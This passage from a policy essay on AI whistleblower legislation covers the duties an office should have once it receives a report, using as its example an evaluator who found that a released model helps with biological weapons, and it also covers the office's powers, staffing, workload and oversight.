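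The guide's objection is about what American legislators are used to, not whether the protection would do harm. It also goes too far when applied to government workers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, that the Act could protect an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut air marshals from certain flights. Some public employees therefore already have this protection, though extending it to workers at private companies would still be a large step for Congress.

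The evaluator would have a decent argument under the first condition, since she has told both her supervisor and the office, but she would have to guess whether three months was a "reasonable period". Her argument under the imminent danger condition is less certain. Anyone can use the model today, but she knows of nobody planning an attack, and her company would say that a danger with no known attacker is not imminent. Congress could remove some of the guesswork by setting a number of days after which an unanswered report counts as a failure.

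The proposal also needs to limit what a whistleblower may publish. Classified information is excluded, but a working jailbreak for making a biological weapon may not be classified, and a newspaper that printed it could cause the attack she wanted to prevent. Congress should protect her if she publishes a warning, but not if she publishes the jailbreak prompts. Even a warning without the prompts tells attackers which model to try. Where there is time, she should have to go to Congress before the press, because a committee can question the company in private.

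## What should the recipient have to do after a report arrives?

An evaluator has less reason to go to a senator or a newspaper if the office she told first does something useful with her report. Congress could specify what officials must do from the day a report arrives until they close the file.

### Expecting nothing to happen

Ganz and Koch call the belief that nobody will act "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing". The best evidence on this is the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). The Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed more than 40,000 of them in 2010. Ninety per cent said it would matter to their decision to report that someone would correct the problem, while 62% said the same of protection from reprisal. In answer to a separate question, 54% said that believing nothing would be done might affect their decision, and 37% said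 the same of fearing suspension, demotion or dismissal.

Federal workers seem to worry more about inaction than about losing their jobs. Even more of them, 74%, were concerned about whether they had enough proof, and 58% were concerned about whether the problem was serious enough.

These respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and they had more job security than most AI researchers. GAO cites an older survey of what employees actually did, which found that in 1983, 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct did not report it. Their most common reason, given by 53%, was that they thought nothing would be done.

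The evidence from AI companies is thinner. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode, Karl Koch described early results from his organisation's survey of AI insiders. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. About half also doubted their own ability to judge risks. Koch gave no sample size, and his organisation distributed the survey partly through its own network, so the 100% figure may not mean much. (AIWI plans to publish a report on a survey of staff at six frontier developers, with trivia about the industry to catch impostors.)

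Still, people in both groups have doubts about proof and seriousness. An office could reduce these doubts by telling workers plainly that they don't need proof and by answering questions from people who haven't decided whether to report.

### Seven duties

There is little research on which duties matter most once a report arrives. Beri and Baker, for example, studied how to attract tips but not how to process them. The clauses below are therefore a starting point for a drafter.

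| Duty | Model clause | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | The office shall confirm receipt within seven days, unless the sender objects or a reply could expose her. | She can't tell whether anyone has her report. |
| Triage | A trained screener shall read every report within one working day and pass any imminent danger to a duty officer at once. | An urgent report waits behind routine ones. |
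| Obtain technical review | Nobody may close a report about a model's capabilities until a qualified specialist has read it. | A screener can discard a report because he doesn't understand it. |
| Investigate or refer | Within 30 days, the office shall investigate, send the report to a body that can act, or close it with written reasons. It shall check what any other body did. | Each agency can assume that another one is handling the problem. |
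| Warn | If serious harm appears imminent, the office shall immediately tell those who can prevent it, sharing only what they need. | The people who could have prevented the harm find out afterwards. |
| Answer | Within three months, the office shall tell the sender what it has done and why. It shall tell her the outcome when it has one. | She concludes that reporting was pointless, and may tell her colleagues so. |
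| Publish | Every year, the office shall publish anonymised figures on reports, outcomes and delays. | Congress can't tell a quiet year from an unread inbox. |

The limits of seven days and three months come from the EU Whistleblower Directive, whose chapter on *External Reporting and Follow-Up* covers how national authorities should handle reports. The directive allows six months for feedback in "duly justified cases". The European Parliament counts the three months from the end of the first week, so a whistleblower could wait about 14 weeks for a substantive reply, only slightly less than the 105 days (15 weeks) possible under the Special Counsel's deadlines.

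Neither deadline helps much if the model is already on sale, so triage needs a much shorter one. The Directive lets authorities deal with serious breaches first when they receive a lot of reports, but sets no deadline for reading them. According to TSA (2011), the agency extended its contact centre's hours to 24 a day in December 2004, mainly so that staff could review threats continuously. An AI office with fewer reports could manage with one specialist on call at night.

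The screener should ask whether people can already use the model, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone can still prevent that harm. The evaluator's report would be urgent on all three questions. If the screener first asked which rule her company had broken, he might never get to these questions.

Some reports don't deserve this much attention. The Directive lets countries allow their authorities to close reports of clearly minor breaches, and repeat reports with no meaningful new information, as long as they give the sender reasons. A similar rule would help the recipient deal with people like those who send the SEC thousands of tips. But Congress should make clear that a second insider who independently confirms a danger has supplied new information. In at least 67% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, somebody had blown the whistle on the same organisation before.

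The Directive requires staff to be trained in handling reports, but not to have expertise in their subject matter. For AI, that would be a serious omission. A specialist from a national laboratory or a university could read the evaluator's transcript, provided he has no stake in her company or its rivals.

When the office investigates, it has to avoid exposing the evaluator who made the report. One inspector general suggested to the Merit Systems Protection Board that an anonymous whistleblower include her own name in a list of people worth interviewing. Investigators would then approach her as one witness among several. The evaluator could list all six people who ran the biosecurity tests, although her managers might still suspect the one who had objected to the release.

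If the office refers her report to another authority instead, it should tell her which one. The Directive requires this, and requires the office to send the report securely. It doesn't require the first authority to check what the second one did, so the model clause adds that duty.

### Warning others

The office may have to act on an imminent danger before it has finished checking the report. In the evaluator's case, the office would probably call the company first, since the company can block the prompts fastest, and then the agencies that deal with biological threats. If other developers' models might have the same weakness, the office could ask those developers to test for it. It could also warn the public without revealing the prompts.

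Officials who pass on a warning might want to name the whistleblower to make it more credible. According to Occupational Health & Safety (2025), a trade magazine, the Office of Special Counsel reveals a whistleblower's identity only if she consents or in extreme cases such as imminent danger. An AI law could use a narrower exception. Engineers can reproduce a jailbreak without knowing who found it, so before naming her, the office should have to explain in writing why the warning wouldn't work without her name.

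False alarms also do harm. If the office told five companies to respond immediately to a harmless transcript, they would take its next call less seriously. The duty officer should therefore try the prompts on the public model before calling anyone outside government, if that takes only an hour or two.

### Answering the sender and the public

The Merit Systems Protection Board has sensible advice on replies, though it was written for managers. If an investigation finds no wrongdoing, the person who reported should hear that her concern was taken seriously, how the investigators reached their conclusion, and that she was right to come forward. If the investigation confirms the problem, she should learn as much about the response as the law permits.

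An AI office would have to leave some information out of its updates to a whistleblower, such as the company's trade secrets or the details of a criminal inquiry. It could still tell an evaluator that a specialist had reproduced her results and that the company had until Friday to respond. California already requires large developers to give monthly updates to an employee who files an internal report, and a federal office could reasonably do the same.

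The annual figures should cover more than the number of reports. Ganz and Koch ask agencies to publish outcomes and processing times. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page about developers' internal channels, suggests measures that a government office could also use: the share of reports that are anonymous, how satisfied whistleblowers are, and how many have left their companies since reporting. AIWI also warns that a low number of reports isn't necessarily good.

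These figures would leave out workers who saw a danger and said nothing. To learn about them, the government could survey AI workers anonymously every year or two, much as the Merit Systems Protection Board did with federal employees.

### A real danger and no broken rule

Suppose the office does all this promptly, and a specialist confirms that the evaluator's company is selling a model that gives serious help with biological weapons. The company broke no law by releasing it. The office's options then depend on the powers Congress has given it.

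Without new powers, the office can test the public model, send its findings to the company and ask for a fix. The company may well agree, because few executives would want to explain later why they had ignored a written warning from the government. If the company refuses, the office can alert other agencies and Congress, and publish a warning.

The office can also look for a violation that the evaluator didn't know about. A release that breaks no federal law might still break a California, New York or EU law, and the office could refer it to the right regulator. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to a comparison by METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, it will require a more detailed safety framework and faster incident reports than California's law does. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce its rules since 2 August 2026.

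An office with no new powers can do much less to investigate a report if the company hasn't released the model. It can't run the prompts, and the company may decline to answer its questions.

A power to demand documents would largely solve that problem. The office could obtain the full test results, managers' messages about them, and any evidence that a fix had worked. It might find that the company had repaired the jailbreak the day after the evaluator left, or that three other tests had gone just as badly. Congress would need to set penalties for withholding or falsifying records. But the documents would cover only tests the company had chosen to run, and the office still couldn't stop the release.

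If the office had the power to require testing, it could make the company run a missing test or give an independent laboratory access to the model. A stronger power would let the office delay a release until the results came in. The equivalent for a model already on sale is withdrawal, which would disrupt every customer who uses it, so the office should be able to order narrower restrictions first, such as blocking certain biology questions or limiting them to verified researchers.

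Congress could limit the office's power to order a delay. For example, it might require the office to get a specialist's written finding of a substantial and specific danger and to give the company 48 hours to reply. The order could expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. An office with these powers could prevent the harm, but it would need far better staff and stronger legal safeguards than one that only asks questions.

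The power to demand documents and testing looks like the best choice for a new office. It would let officials find out whether the evaluator is right without letting them stop a product because of one report. Congress could add a power to delay products once the office had shown that it could judge reports well, although the office would then be unable to delay a very dangerous model that arrived before Congress acted.

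### Regulation by complaint

Companies could object that an office with such powers would regulate through individual complaints. Congress would have passed no rule against releasing the model, yet one employee's report could start an inquiry and perhaps delay the launch, under a standard the company couldn't have known in advance. A disgruntled worker or a rival might also use the office to cause trouble. That worry has some basis, since the June export controls on Anthropic's models reportedly followed a warning from another company's chief executive.

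The Institute for Law & AI describes AI whistleblower laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority". On that view, a report only tells officials where to look, and they must then check the facts. The sender's motive matters less if the office can reproduce the result. This reasoning works for an office that can demand documents or tests, but not for one that can delay a release, because a delay is regulation whatever prompted it. Congress would have to write the standard for delaying a release into law and make it apply equally to dangers that officials discover on their own.

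Another objection is that companies may test less if reports lead to inquiries and delays. A company that runs hundreds of biosecurity tests could face more of both than a careless rival that runs none, because its many testers might find something alarming to report.

In 2025, California's working group seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only if the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold warned that such a limit would "perversely discourage" companies from adopting strong policies. Letting the office act only against companies that had broken their own safety frameworks would have the same effect.

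The office could reduce companies' incentive to avoid testing by treating a danger that the company found and promptly fixed as a reason to close the file. It could also ask companies that report few problems to show what they tested. Neither step would remove the incentive entirely. A general duty to test would do more, but it would apply to every developer and so fits awkwardly in a whistleblower bill.

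### How many reports, and who reads them

The staff an office needs depends on how many reports it receives and how many are serious. In an invented example, an office receives either 300 or 3,000 reports a year, and 40 are serious in both cases. Screening takes half an hour per report, and each serious report needs 40 hours of expert work.

| Invented example | 300 reports | 3,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
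| Screening every report | 150 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Expert work on the 40 serious reports | 1,600 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Total | 1,750 hours | 3,100 hours |
| Serious reports that survive general screening (60% recognised) | 24 | 24 |
| Serious reports that survive expert screening (90% recognised) | 36 | 36 |

A higher volume of reports is manageable by itself. Ten times as many reports add only 77% to the workload, raising it from roughly one person's working year to a little under two, because most of the work in the smaller office goes into the serious reports.

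The choice of screener matters more. General screeners keep 16 of the 40 serious reports from ever reaching an expert, while expert screeners miss only four. Hiring more general screeners would clear the queue sooner, but they would presumably still miss the same kinds of report.

The weaker office would also look more efficient. It would spend 960 expert hours on the 24 reports it recognised, instead of the 1,600 needed for all 40, and could announce that it had cut costs and cleared its backlog.

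A high volume of reports does more damage when false alarms get through screening. Suppose that screeners also pass on 5% of the reports that aren't serious, and that an expert needs four hours to dismiss each one. This would waste 52 hours of expert time a year with 300 reports, and 592 hours with 3,000. At the higher volume, experts would see 148 false alarms, more than four for every serious report that reached them, and might start to skim.

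The obvious solution is to give insiders a separate queue and have experts read every report in it. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that perhaps a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to frontier AI to see its most serious risks, and guessed that there might be dozens of whistleblowers among them. If so, a queue of 3,000 reports would mostly come from people with no inside knowledge.

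Chatbots may make that queue longer, although the SEC's totals don't clearly show the surge that whistleblower lawyers describe. Chatbots could also make weak reports harder to spot, because a person with no evidence can now write ten fluent pages about a dangerous model.

The office should not reject reports for looking machine-written, since a nervous insider might use a chatbot to tidy her prose or disguise her style. It should instead ask for details that only an insider would have, such as the internal name of the model or the date of a test. It should also warn workers not to draft their reports on their employer's chatbot.

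### If the office neglects a report

Even a well-staffed office might leave the evaluator's report unread. Deadlines help only if somebody notices when officials miss them.

The simplest safeguard is for the office's software to automatically send the case number and a short description to the department's inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress if the office misses a deadline. The transcript would stay where it was. The evaluator wouldn't have to start again with a new agency, or even know that the deadline had passed. For a report marked urgent, the deadline should fall within days rather than months.

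An automatic alert wouldn't catch a report that the office had closed on time for a bad reason. Each year, the inspector general should review a sample of closed files with the help of outside experts. The inspector general could also send in invented reports, some serious and some not, to see how many the screeners recognised. That would directly measure the recognition rate, which was 60% or 90% in the example. Regular tests might reveal a weakness like the one behind the Madoff failure before it did harm.

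The Directive requires authorities to review their own procedures at least every three years, which is slow for AI. An office reviewing itself may not realise that it has been dismissing good reports, so an annual outside review would be better.

Congress should receive the inspector general's findings directly, along with the office's figures. It should also get a confidential list of serious cases that remained open because no official had the power to act. If the evaluator's case stayed on that list for a year, members could decide whether to change the law.

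Funding is harder to protect. The Directive requires only that authorities have "adequate resources", which a government can interpret as it likes. Congress could fund the office for several years at a time, set a minimum number of specialists, and require the duty officer to keep working during a government shutdown. A later Congress could still cut the budget, and a president could leave the specialist posts empty. The law could at least require the office to tell Congress within a week if it no longer had anyone qualified to read a report like the evaluator's.
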